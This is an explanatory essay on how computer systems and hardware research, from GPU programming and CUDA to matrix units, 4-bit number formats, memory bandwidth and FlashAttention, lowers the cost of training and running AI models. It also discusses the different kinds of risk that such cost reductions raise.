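# How computer systems and hardware research spills over into AI capability

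## What counts as a spillover from systems research into AI?

Computer systems research is the study of how computers run programs. It covers the design of chips and the links between them, the compilers that translate code into instructions for a particular chip, and the software that shares one large machine among many users. Most researchers in the field want more computing for less money, time or electricity. Weather forecasters, film studios and banks have long relied on the results, and over the past decade or so AI developers have too.

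Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters little by little until the network does well on examples. Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Anything that makes matrix multiplication cheaper therefore makes AI cheaper for anyone to build, whatever their purpose.

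A spillover is an effect of research on a field, or on a group of users, other than the one the researchers worked for. When work on graphics chips helps neural networks, the benefit passes from one field to another. When an AI company speeds up its own models and publishes the method, the benefit stays inside AI but reaches competitors, hobbyists and criminals the company wasn't trying to help. Spillovers between users of the same technology are easy to predict, unlike those between fields, and are probably the more common kind now that so much systems research has AI as its stated purpose.

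People often call such research dual use, meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful ends. The label fits loosely, because a paper on faster matrix multiplication contains nothing about viruses or cyberattacks, unlike a paper that describes a dangerous virus. It changes the price of computation, so the argument about its risks has to start with how that change comes about.

### From the model down to the silicon

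A developer who wants her network to multiply two matrices writes a line of code in a framework, a software library such as PyTorch in which a few hundred lines can describe a whole model. People who work on frameworks try to keep this code short without making it slow. A compiler then turns her description into instructions for the chip at hand. Compiler researchers look for ways to rearrange the computation to save work, such as merging two steps so that the chip doesn't have to write the intermediate result to memory and read it back. They also try to make one description run well on chips from different makers.

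The instructions call kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator. An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's TPU. A good kernel for matrix multiplication cuts the matrices into tiles, brings each tile close to the arithmetic units and uses it as often as possible before fetching the next. This reuse helps because the main constraint is usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. The units can often work faster than the data arrives. Chip designers address the same constraint by widening the paths to memory, and they also try to increase the arithmetic done per second and reduce the electricity used per operation.

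One chip is rarely enough for a large model. The interconnect, the wiring and switches between chips, carries partial results from one chip to another, and its designers try to move more data per second with less delay. Cluster software divides the model and its data among the chips, schedules jobs and restarts work when a machine fails. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, an early paper on training with off-the-shelf parts, distinguished scaling out, which uses many machines, from scaling up, which uses GPUs that do more arithmetic than ordinary processors, and warned that each brings its own engineering problems. Developers of large models now combine the two approaches.

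### What a training run costs

The work of all these people meets in one equation:

cost = operations needed ÷ (peak rate × utilisation) × price per chip-second

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations it could do each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real workload achieves.

A hypothetical training run needs 10^24 operations and uses chips that peak at 10^15 operations a second and rent for $2 an hour each. At 40% utilisation, a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run needs 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds. That is about 694,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million, and a thousand chips would finish in 29 days. With the same model, chips and rent, 20% utilisation would double this to about 1.39 million chip-hours, $2.8 million and 58 days, and the extra $1.4 million would pay for time the chips spend waiting.

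Chip designers raise the peak rate, or lower the price of a chip that reaches it. People who work on kernels, compilers, interconnects and cluster software mostly raise utilisation. Reducing the number of operations is mainly the work of AI researchers, who look for training methods that get the same performance from less arithmetic. These roles overlap. For instance, a chip that multiplies shorter, less precise numbers has a higher peak rate, but this helps only because neural network algorithms tolerate the imprecision. Because the terms multiply, separate improvements do too. Doubling the peak rate for the same rent, doubling utilisation and halving the operations would together cut the cost of the run to an eighth.

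The equation is true by definition, so only its inputs can be disputed. It covers a single run and leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. A change in one term can also offset a change in another. If better software makes a chip twice as useful, the chip's owner may raise the rent and capture part of the saving. A developer can use the rest to spend less or to build a bigger model. This choice separates the access effect (more actors can afford a given performance) from the performance effect (each actor gets more for the same money).

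### How graphics research reached AI

In 2000, GPUs were used to draw video games. Ian Buck, who was then at Stanford University, later told The Next Platform, a trade publication, that a game ran a tiny program of perhaps four or eight instructions on each of a million pixels, sixty times a second. GPUs were therefore good at doing the same small job on many pieces of data at once, and Buck's group soon noticed that matrix multiplication is this kind of job. To use a GPU for it, the group had to trick the graphics software into drawing a triangle that in effect performed the multiplication. Buck said in Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview* that moving a program to a GPU took a doctorate in computer graphics.

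*Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) offered a way round this. Brook extended the programming language C and came with a compiler and supporting software. The programmer described a stream, a collection of data elements that all need similar work, and the compiler handled the triangles. The team tested it on two basic linear algebra routines, image segmentation, the fast Fourier transform (which splits a signal into frequencies) and ray tracing (which follows light through a scene). Brook programs performed about as well as hand-written GPU code and ran up to seven times faster than the same applications on an ordinary processor, or CPU. The team did not train a neural network, but one of the linear algebra routines multiplies a matrix by a vector, which is the main operation a neural network layer performs on its input.

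The money came from companies and government agencies. Stanford University Graphics Lab's *Sponsors* page lists IBM, Sony, the rival GPU makers ATI and NVIDIA, the US Department of Energy, and DARPA, the US military's research agency. NVIDIA also paid for Buck's fellowship. The language was a joint effort with Merrimac, a Stanford supercomputer project funded by a centre for simulating turbulence.

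A careful reviewer for one of these sponsors in 2004 could have predicted cheap linear algebra on consumer hardware. To foresee its use in AI, the reviewer would also have had to bet on neural networks, which were deeply unfashionable then. In his interview with Tom's Hardware, Buck does list AI, along with computer vision and data mining, among the fields that a vastly faster PC stood to transform. But he was speaking years afterwards, as NVIDIA's software director for GPU computing, and hindsight may have shaped his account. The lab's own introduction, Stanford University Graphics Lab's *BrookGPU*, is more modest and discusses moving work from CPUs to graphics hardware and finding the right abstraction for both programmers and chip designers.

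Buck took the idea to NVIDIA and started CUDA there with one other engineer. He dates the move to 2005, while NVIDIA's biography of him says 2004. Brook had limited programmers to a narrow pattern of memory access because the graphics chips of the day allowed little else. CUDA gave them a huge number of threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side, and let every thread read and write anywhere in memory. A second team wrote libraries of ready-made routines at the same time.

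When NVIDIA (2006) announced CUDA that November, it named product design, data analysis, technical computing and game physics as uses, but did not mention AI. It quoted a firm that ran simulations for mobile-phone makers and another that analysed seismic surveys for oil exploration. Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) reported that the first cards cost $599 and $449, and that NVIDIA aimed them initially at hardcore gamers. This helped science, because the mass market for gaming cards let university laboratories buy a parallel computer at a consumer price.

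Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, did aim to improve AI. They also worked at Stanford, with funding from DARPA and the US Navy, and they wanted to train deep belief networks, a layered kind of neural network that learns from unlabelled data. They wanted to train networks with 100 million parameters, but the published examples they found had between 1.6 and 3.8 million, partly because training on a CPU was so slow.

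Much of their effort went into keeping the card busy. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds on their gaming card, and by their account the card spent only 0.5% of that time computing and the rest moving data in and out. Moving the data for 25 multiplications at once could raise the computing share to as much as 25%, so they kept the parameters permanently in the card's memory and sent the training examples over in large batches. The remedy was sound, although the percentages cannot be exact, since 0.5% of 20 milliseconds is a tenth of a millisecond, and doing the two billion operations in that time would take a card about twenty times faster than any of that generation.

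Their largest fully connected network, with 45 million parameters, then processed a million examples in 29 minutes. Highly optimised code on a dual-core CPU took more than a day, about 73 times as long. The time needed for a four-layer network of about 100 million parameters fell from several weeks to around a day. They promised to release their source code.

They were not the first to run a neural network on a graphics chip. They cite a 2006 paper, from a workshop on handwriting recognition, that did so with convolutional networks, a type suited to images. CUDA launched that same year, so a reader of that small literature could have guessed that it might be used for neural networks. The press release suggests that NVIDIA did not have this use in mind.

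The next step came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet, a neural network that recognised the contents of photographs. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) credits it with starting the present approach to AI. According to PC Gamer, Krizhevsky trained it on one computer with two NVIDIA cards, using CUDA code he wrote himself. Very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all of them did afterwards, according to the University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved*. CUDA was only part of the reason for this change. The theory was already decades old, but according to TechSpot it had lacked computing power, which CUDA helped supply, and a large enough set of pictures, which came from a Stanford project named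 ImageNet.

In their 2009 paper, Raina and his co-authors wrote that graphics processors could "revolutionize the applicability" of their methods and that larger models might perform much better. They expected the gains to come from unlabelled data, but AlexNet learned from photographs that people had labelled.

NVIDIA seems to have been late to foresee the spillover into AI, though it had more to gain from a correct forecast than anyone. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, decided to build a supercomputer for AI after Sutskever showed him AlexNet, according to Fortune (2024). Before that, the company sometimes did not answer Hinton's emails, according to a LessWrong review of *The Thinking Machine*, a history of NVIDIA. The same review notes that for about a decade the company's results gave people reason to doubt its bet on parallel computing.

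A specialist who happened to read the right papers could have foreseen each step from the one before it, two or three years ahead. Based on the surviving evidence, nobody could have foreseen the whole path in 2004. After 2012, the effects on AI became easier to foresee because NVIDIA and its rivals began to design for AI on purpose. Anyone who publishes a faster kernel for neural networks today should expect it to speed them up, but can't be certain who will use it or for what.

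### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the hardware and software of its day, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, whose theory went largely unused for what she calls "lost decades" because the processors of the time were bad at the parallel arithmetic they need. Neural networks succeeded after graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed for video games, turned out to be good at that arithmetic. She compares a network that took 16,000 CPU cores with a later effort at the same task that took two CPU cores and four GPUs.

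That comparison also suggests what would have happened without Brook. Someone with 16,000 cores could train a large network without any GPU, so neural networks would probably have succeeded eventually without the graphics work. The graphics work made that happen sooner and let two students do what had otherwise taken a corporation. Even without CUDA, there was another way to program GPUs for general computing, because AMD, which bought ATI, was promoting Brook as its own language for this by the time of Buck's interview.

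The results of Raina and colleagues show the lottery on a small scale. Their card sped up the smallest fully connected network about 13 times and the largest about 73 times. The gain was only about 10 times for a network made of overlapping patches, whose arithmetic breaks up into many small matrices. These differences give a researcher using that card a reason to make the next network large and fully connected. For another method, sparse coding, they replaced the established solver with one that updates every coordinate in parallel, because it suited the hardware. The new solver ran 5 to 15 times faster than the earlier code.

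Since then, the influence has begun to run both ways. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, engineers at Google DeepMind, describe the loop in a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects. Chips handle matrix multiplication efficiently, so methods built on it do well, and companies then build more specialised chips for those methods. Anyone who can restate a problem as a series of matrix multiplications can use decades of work on compilers and accelerators, while others may have to wait for a chip that nobody has a reason to build.

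Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also put the case against calling this a lottery. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that the methods that make the best use of growing compute win in the end, and on that view neural networks won fairly. This is hard to settle because nobody built equally good chips for the methods that lost. The weak version of Hooker's claim, that hardware affects when an idea succeeds and how much that costs, is well supported and is enough to explain spillovers. The strong version, that better ideas than neural networks have been neglected because no suitable chip exists, is possible but almost impossible to test. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that concentrating on whatever suits existing machines speeds up progress there but delays other ideas, possibly including text diffusion models.

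If hardware influences which methods succeed, hardware designers could in principle steer AI towards methods that are easier to inspect or control. This idea has some merit. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a loose reply to Hooker from researchers in language processing, points out that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for machines that are not yet common and so creating a market for them.

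The history is discouraging, however. Nobody was steering the research in 2004 or 2006, and the people closest to it did not know where it would lead. Today commercial demand influences chip design far more than any university group can. Anyone trying to steer would also need to know which methods are safer, years before they had been built at scale. The proposed remedies for the hardware lottery are themselves efficiency research. Hooker wants to make it cheaper and quicker to try new combinations of hardware, software and algorithm, and the SIGARCH post recommends chips that are more general and easier to program. Both would give a wider range of ideas a fair trial, but they would also produce more spillovers that nobody can foresee. A games chip could serve oil exploration and then AI because it was general.

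### Three things people mean by harm

People who say that a systems result could do harm may mean that it lets more actors misuse AI, speeds up progress at the frontier, or makes a state lose its technical lead. These worries require different evidence, and a result can raise one without the others. A published method that lifted everyone's utilisation from 20% to 40% would cut the cost of the training run above from $2.8 million to $1.4 million.

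The worry about misuse by more actors concerns those with small budgets. A group with $2 million can now afford the training run, which it could not before. How bad that is depends on what a model of that size can do, whether the group could have downloaded an equivalent one for free, and whether money was the obstacle. If the group mainly lacked skill or laboratory equipment, the method changes little.

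Systems research can speed up progress at the frontier even when no new actor is involved and no one has bad intentions. If it doubles the useful arithmetic that a leading company gets from a fixed budget, the company trains a more capable model sooner than it otherwise would. The harm, if there is one, is that companies, regulators and everyone else have less time to find out what such models do and to prepare for them. Someone who thinks AI progress is good and not too fast will count the same effect as a benefit.

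The worry behind export controls on chips is that a state will lose its lead over its rivals. If a published method doubles the useful output of both sides, the ratio between them does not change. Publication narrows the gap when the leader already had the method in private, or when the method helps most on the inferior chips the other side is limited to.

A systems advance can affect frontier progress, misuse and a country's lead differently, depending on who can use it. A new accelerator that only the richest companies can buy speeds up frontier progress but does little for a small group of criminals. A technique for running modest models on old gaming cards helps such a group but does little for the frontier. A leading laboratory that keeps its best kernels secret protects its country's lead and keeps the kernels from misusers, without slowing progress on its own models.

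On this accounting, the path from Brook to AlexNet counts as faster progress. People rarely mention that it was also a transfer between countries. The US military's research agency helped pay for Brook, an American company turned the idea into a product, and a university in Canada produced the decisive result. Canada is an ally, so few in Washington would have minded, but the cards were consumer goods that two students in a less friendly country could also have bought.

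## How do new chip designs make AI models cheaper to train and run?

Chip designers can raise the peak rate in the cost equation above by fitting more arithmetic units onto each chip, and they can raise utilisation by supplying data faster. Over the past decade they have greatly raised peak rates, mostly by building chips that do little except multiply matrices and by using fewer bits for each number. Memory has improved more slowly and now determines much of the cost of running a model.

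### Matrix units

An ordinary processor uses most of its energy fetching instructions, decoding them and collecting the numbers involved, rather than doing arithmetic. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, put this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction in slides for a US National Academies workshop, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024). That is twenty times the 1.5 picojoules it takes to multiply two 16-bit numbers and add the result to a total. A matrix unit is a circuit that multiplies two small matrices in a single instruction. The arithmetic then takes 110 picojoules, and the overhead is only about a quarter of that.

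Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in service since 2015, applied this idea extensively. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) traces the project to a 2013 projection that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. It was built only for inference, which means running a trained model.

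The core of the TPU is a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 cells. The chip first loads one weight (a parameter of the network) into each cell. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to a partial sum from the cell above, and passes the result down. The final sums leave at the bottom. The chip therefore reads each input once and uses it 256 times, which saves power because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than the arithmetic. The 65,536 cells each do a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second, which gives the peak rate of 92 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's matrix units use a slightly different version of this method, according to *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019).

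On six of Google's own programs, the TPU was on average about 15 to 30 times as fast as an NVIDIA K80 graphics card or an Intel server processor, but on one of them it was only 1.2 times as fast as the Intel processor. Google ran these tests itself and left out NVIDIA's newer Maxwell cards, which lacked the protection against memory errors that Google required.

### Shorter numbers

Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes a smaller circuit, so more multipliers fit on a chip. These numbers also take fewer bytes to store and move. Jouppi and colleagues reported that multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers.

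The first TPU used 8-bit numbers to run models. Training with such low precision is harder because it adjusts the parameters by tiny amounts, which coarse rounding can wipe out. Developers moved from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8, and they are now trying 4. NVIDIA says its Rubin accelerator, now in full production, can perform 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion for training at 4 bits.

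The 4-bit numbers in NVIDIA's NVFP4 format can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To cover a useful range, the chip splits each matrix into blocks of 16 numbers and stores an 8-bit scale factor with each block, chosen so that dividing by it turns the block's largest number into 6. If the largest number is 0.30, the scale factor is 0.05. In the same block, 0.11 becomes 2.2, rounds to 2 and comes back as 0.10, while 0.01 becomes 0.2 and rounds to 0.

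If many small adjustments disappeared like this, training would drift. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes NVIDIA's remedies. One is to round gradients up or down at random. Gradients are the values the training program uses to adjust each parameter. A gradient of 0.2 becomes 0.5 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise, so the rounded value still averages 0.2. Another remedy is to mix the numbers in a block before rounding, so that one very large value doesn't make the rest lose precision.

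Engineers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit version. It did somewhat worse on coding, at 56.7% against 59.5%, but the engineers suspect that difference is noise.

Training with 4-bit numbers saves less time than the chips' peak speeds suggest. Training failed when every layer used 4-bit numbers, so the team kept 16% of the main layers at 16 bits. On Blackwell, the generation of NVIDIA chips before Rubin, 4-bit arithmetic runs four times as fast as 16-bit in the GB200 version and six times as fast in the GB300. If 84% of the work runs at the higher speed and the rest at the old speed, the whole job runs about 2.7 times as fast on the GB200 and 3.3 times as fast on the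 GB300. NVIDIA's report includes accuracy tests but no measurements of running time. It is also uncertain whether results of this kind hold for the largest models. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes on medium-sized models and leaves larger production runs to future work.

### Memory and the roofline model

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) feeds the arithmetic units faster. Manufacturers stack memory chips on top of one another and place the stack right beside the processor, where there is room for thousands of short wires. The first TPU used ordinary memory and could read 34 billion bytes a second. NVIDIA's H100, with HBM, reads 3.35 trillion, and Rubin reads 19.2 trillion. (Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gave 22 trillion for Rubin, so some published comparisons use a higher figure than NVIDIA's current one.)

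Whether a program needs more arithmetic or more bandwidth depends on how much it does with each byte it reads. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this into a simple rule:

attainable rate = min(peak rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a graph, the rule looks like a roof, with a slope where memory is the limit and a flat top where arithmetic is. The two meet at the ridge point, which is the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. One example is an AMD Opteron computer that could do 17.6 billion operations and read 15 billion bytes a second. A program that did one operation per byte could reach at most 15 billion operations a second. At two operations per byte, the memory could support 30 billion, so the arithmetic units became the limit at 17.6 billion. AMD's next model had over four times the peak rate but the same bandwidth, so a program doing one operation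 per byte ran no faster.

Language models put modern chips in the same position. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter the model uses. At 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. This limits Rubin to at most 19.2 trillion operations a second, or 0.5% of its 16-bit peak. A model with 8 billion parameters fills about 16 billion bytes, so for each token, reading the parameters takes 0.83 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.004 milliseconds.

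Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves the bytes a chip reads per token, so it can produce tokens twice as fast. Utilisation still falls, to only 0.2%, because the chip's peak arithmetic rate more than quadruples.

Batching, which means producing tokens for many users at once, helps much more. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everyone in the batch before fetching the next. The rule gives these upper limits for Rubin at 16 bits:

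| Users served at once | Operations per byte | Attainable rate (trillion per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19.2 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 16 | 307 | 8% |
| 64 | 64 | 1,229 | 31% |
| 256 | 256 | 4,000 | 100% |

Real systems fall short of these limits. Each user's conversation has its own stored intermediate results, which the chip can't share across a batch. The step that reads them, called attention, performs about one operation per byte in its standard form, according to *GQLA* (2026), so researchers rewrite attention to reduce memory traffic. Users also dislike waiting while a batch fills up. One Google application had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which limited the K80 to 37% of its highest possible throughput and the TPU to 80%.

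During training and prompt reading, a chip can process thousands of tokens together and come close to its peak arithmetic speed. Faster arithmetic therefore mostly makes training cheaper, while faster memory mostly makes it cheaper to answer users. NVIDIA's H20-3e has reduced arithmetic speed because of US export rules. According to *GQLA*, it does about a seventh as much arithmetic per second as the H800 but has more memory bandwidth, and its ridge point, the ratio of peak arithmetic to memory bandwidth, is about 31 operations per byte instead of 295. It should produce tokens faster than the H800 for a single user, though it would be far slower at training.

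Google's first TPU had already run into this problem, with four of the six test programs limited by memory bandwidth. In Google's simulations, quadrupling the memory bandwidth tripled the chip's speed on average, while quadrupling the clock speed barely helped those four programs. A larger array made the chip slightly slower. One program used a 600 by 600 matrix, which the 256-wide array covered in nine steps, taking 18 microseconds in total. A 512-wide array needed only four steps, but each took four times as long and much of the array was empty, so the total rose to 32 microseconds.

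### Links between chips

A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up a trillion bytes. A Rubin chip holds 288 billion bytes, so the model needs at least four chips. Spreading it over more chips makes reading it faster, because they all read their own parts at the same time. The 72 Rubin chips in one of NVIDIA's racks together read about 1,400 trillion bytes a second.

But the chips then have to exchange partial results at almost every layer, and the links between them are slower than their memory. A Rubin chip can exchange 3 trillion bytes a second with the other chips in its rack and 0.45 trillion with the wider network. The roofline rule applies to these links too. To keep its 8-bit units fully used, the chip has to do about 900 operations for each byte it reads from memory, 5,800 for each byte it exchanges within the rack and 39,000 for each byte it exchanges outside.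 So designers connect as many chips as they can with the fastest links, and engineers try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data inside one rack.

### How fast computing has become cheaper

The usual measure of progress is price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance for 32-bit operations doubled every two years or a little more.

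Epoch AI estimated that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025 (plausible range 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. These figures use peak rates from data sheets. They also value Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

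Developers of frontier models have put the savings from cheaper chips into bigger models, and their total spending has still risen. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used for the largest language models grows about 5 times a year, while training costs grow 3.5 times. Cheaper chips roughly account for the gap, since multiplying 3.5 by 1.49, the yearly growth in computing per dollar, gives 5.2.

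The cost per token can fall faster than these figures suggest. NVIDIA cites an April 2026 benchmark in which its B200, a Blackwell chip, ran an open-weight model for $0.02 per million tokens, compared with $0.09 for the H100. Some of the difference comes from the chips running different software, and the H100 was also giving each user slightly faster answers. NVIDIA advertises a further tenfold cut for Rubin, but says the underlying performance figures may change.

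### Number formats or transistors?

Shorter numbers make progress harder to measure, because a 4-bit operation does less than a 32-bit one. Epoch AI's newer estimate multiplies each chip's rate by the width of its numbers, so a chip that halves the width and doubles the rate scores no higher. Most of the 49% therefore comes from other kinds of progress. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that single-chip performance grew by 36% a year with the format held at 16 bits, and that new formats and matrix units added to that.

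The peak rate of a single NVIDIA chip for inference rose about 5,000-fold in the 12 years to 2024. Dally's slides contain the clearest breakdown of this rise, which he divides roughly as follows. The doublings are calculated from his factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic each | 12.5 | 3.6 |
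| Smaller transistors | 3 | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros in the network | 2 | 1.0 |
| Larger chips | 2 | 1.0 |

On this account, number formats contributed three times as many doublings as smaller transistors did. The comparison overstates the newer chips' advantage because it compares 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024 and ignores price. The speedup from skipping zeros also applies only to networks with enough zeros in the right places. NVIDIA's headline rates for the H100 include this speedup, and NVIDIA notes in a footnote that they are half as high without it.

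The split may also understate the contribution of transistors. *The accelerator wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) argues that specialised designs depend on the number of transistors available, and that the returns from specialisation will diminish as that number stops growing. The number is still growing for now. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, though it needs two pieces of silicon to hold them.

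The two largest gains in the table will be hard to repeat. A 4-bit number can be halved in width only twice more, and the overhead on matrix instructions is already so small that removing all of it would save only about a fifth of the energy. Dally expects another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from better number formats, better ways of skipping zeros and less data movement. That is possible, but more of the future gains will probably have to come from memory and manufacturing.

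### Which gains depend on publication?

University research supplied several of the ideas behind these chips. Jouppi and colleagues cite work on systolic arrays from 1980, and the roofline model came from the University of California, Berkeley. NVIDIA's recipe for 4-bit training draws on earlier papers about random rounding and mixing numbers to reduce large values, some published in the same year as the recipe.

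*AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) calls the TPU the first commercially successful processor based on a systolic array. The TPU came more than 35 years after the work on systolic arrays that Google's engineers cite. Besides the published research, that success required a company with a large enough demand for matrix multiplication and the money to build a chip for it. The gap was shorter for random rounding of gradients. NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe came nine years after the 2016 paper on the technique that its report cites.

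Companies did most of the work of turning ideas into products, including chip layout, the links between chips and the supporting software. Google used the TPU for about two years before publishing its paper. NVIDIA, which sells the chips its 4-bit recipe runs on, published the recipe and added support for it to its software library. Companies decide what to publish and when for commercial reasons, and a university's publication policy doesn't affect those decisions.

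Smaller transistors and stacked memory come from manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Rubin, relies on factories and experience that nobody can copy from a paper. Academics could have slowed some of the progress in matrix units and number formats by withholding their results, but there is no good way to estimate how much, because companies also worked on both.

### Beyond digital electronics

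Analogue chips store each weight as a physical property, such as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. A voltage across the device produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up by themselves. The multiplication happens inside the memory, so the chip doesn't have to fetch the weights, the step that takes the most time and energy when a model serves a single user. The difficulties are electrical noise and the energy needed to convert signals to digital form and back. Laboratories have run small trained networks this way, but nothing close to the size of a leading language model.

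Optical computing uses light to do the multiplication. It can be very fast, but the weights are usually still stored in electronic memory, so it doesn't remove the bandwidth problem by itself. Light is already useful for carrying data between chips. According to Hashrate Index, NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 network switch has optical connections built into the chip package.

Thermodynamic computers use random fluctuations in a circuit to draw the many samples from probability distributions that some AI methods need. Developers have built small prototypes and predict large energy savings for full-sized models, but they have not yet demonstrated them. ARIA, a British public research funder, supports unconventional hardware for AI, but all 24 accelerators in Epoch AI's price-performance estimate are digital electronic chips. If analogue hardware succeeds, research on shorter number formats will have helped,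 because a network that can tolerate 4-bit rounding can probably tolerate some electrical noise too.

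## How does software get more AI work out of the same chips?

Software can raise a chip's utilisation, though not its peak rate. It does this mostly by moving less data and wasting less memory, which sometimes requires extra arithmetic. Developers can get these gains by installing a free library, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured and bought.

### Attention without the score matrix

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of typically 64 or 128 numbers. It multiplies the token's query by every key, which gives one score for each pair of tokens. A function called softmax then turns the token's scores into weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values. Each layer runs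 many copies of this procedure, called heads, in parallel.

For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head computes 8,192 × 8,192 scores, or about 67 million. At 2 bytes each, they take up 134 MB. A standard program writes the scores to the chip's main memory, reads them back to apply softmax, writes out the resulting weights, and reads those back to average the values. These four transfers move 537 MB, although the queries, keys, values and outputs together take up only 8.4 MB (with 128 numbers per token in each). NVIDIA's A100 moves at least 1.5 trillion bytes a second, so the transfers take up to 0.36 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take only 0.11 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 312 trillion operations a second.

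*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed most of this traffic by never storing the full matrix of scores. Each of the A100's 108 processors has 192 KB of fast memory beside its arithmetic units, and together these memories are about ten times as fast as the main memory. The kernel loads a block of keys and values into the fast memory, computes the scores for one tile of the matrix, uses them and discards them.

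Softmax makes this difficult, because the weights depend on the sum over a whole row and the kernel only ever has part of the row. The solution is a running softmax. For each query, the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), a running sum (ℓ) and a running total of weighted values (o). When a new block arrives with scores s and values v, it updates all three:

m′ = max(m, largest s)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

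o′ = e^(m − m′) × o + Σ e^(s − m′) × v

After the last block, the output is o ÷ ℓ. Subtracting the largest score keeps the exponentials from becoming too large to store. Whenever a larger score appears, the factor e^(m − m′) corrects the old totals.

Suppose the first block has scores of 1 and 2, with values of 10 and 20. Then the maximum score m is 2, the sum of the weights ℓ is 1.368, and the weighted sum of the values o is 23.68. The second block has one score of 3, with a value of 30. The maximum is now 3, so the kernel multiplies both sums by e^(2−3), or 0.368, which gives 0.503 and 8.71. It then adds 1 to the first and 30 to the second. The output is 38.71 ÷ 1.503, or 25.75, the same result as handling all three scores at once.

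Training uses the attention weights a second time, to compute gradients, and the kernel recalculates them from the queries and keys because that is faster than fetching them from memory. In a test on an A100 with the attention settings of GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model, recalculating the weights increased the arithmetic by 13%, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

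FlashAttention's memory traffic still grows with the square of the text's length. For N tokens, d numbers per query and room for M numbers in fast memory, standard attention makes on the order of N² + Nd memory accesses, and FlashAttention makes on the order of N²d²/M. FlashAttention makes fewer because d² is several times smaller than M on real chips. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate at every size of fast memory.

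The FlashAttention paper describes both tiling and recalculation as established techniques. Most earlier attempts to speed up attention approximated it to reduce the number of operations, but many ran no faster in practice because memory traffic limited their speed.

The main tests were complete training runs on eight A100s. GPT-2 reached essentially the same quality with each version of the code.

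| Model | Earlier code | Time with earlier code | Time with FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | NVIDIA's record-setting version | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| GPT-2 small | NVIDIA's Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 small | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 medium | NVIDIA's Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days |
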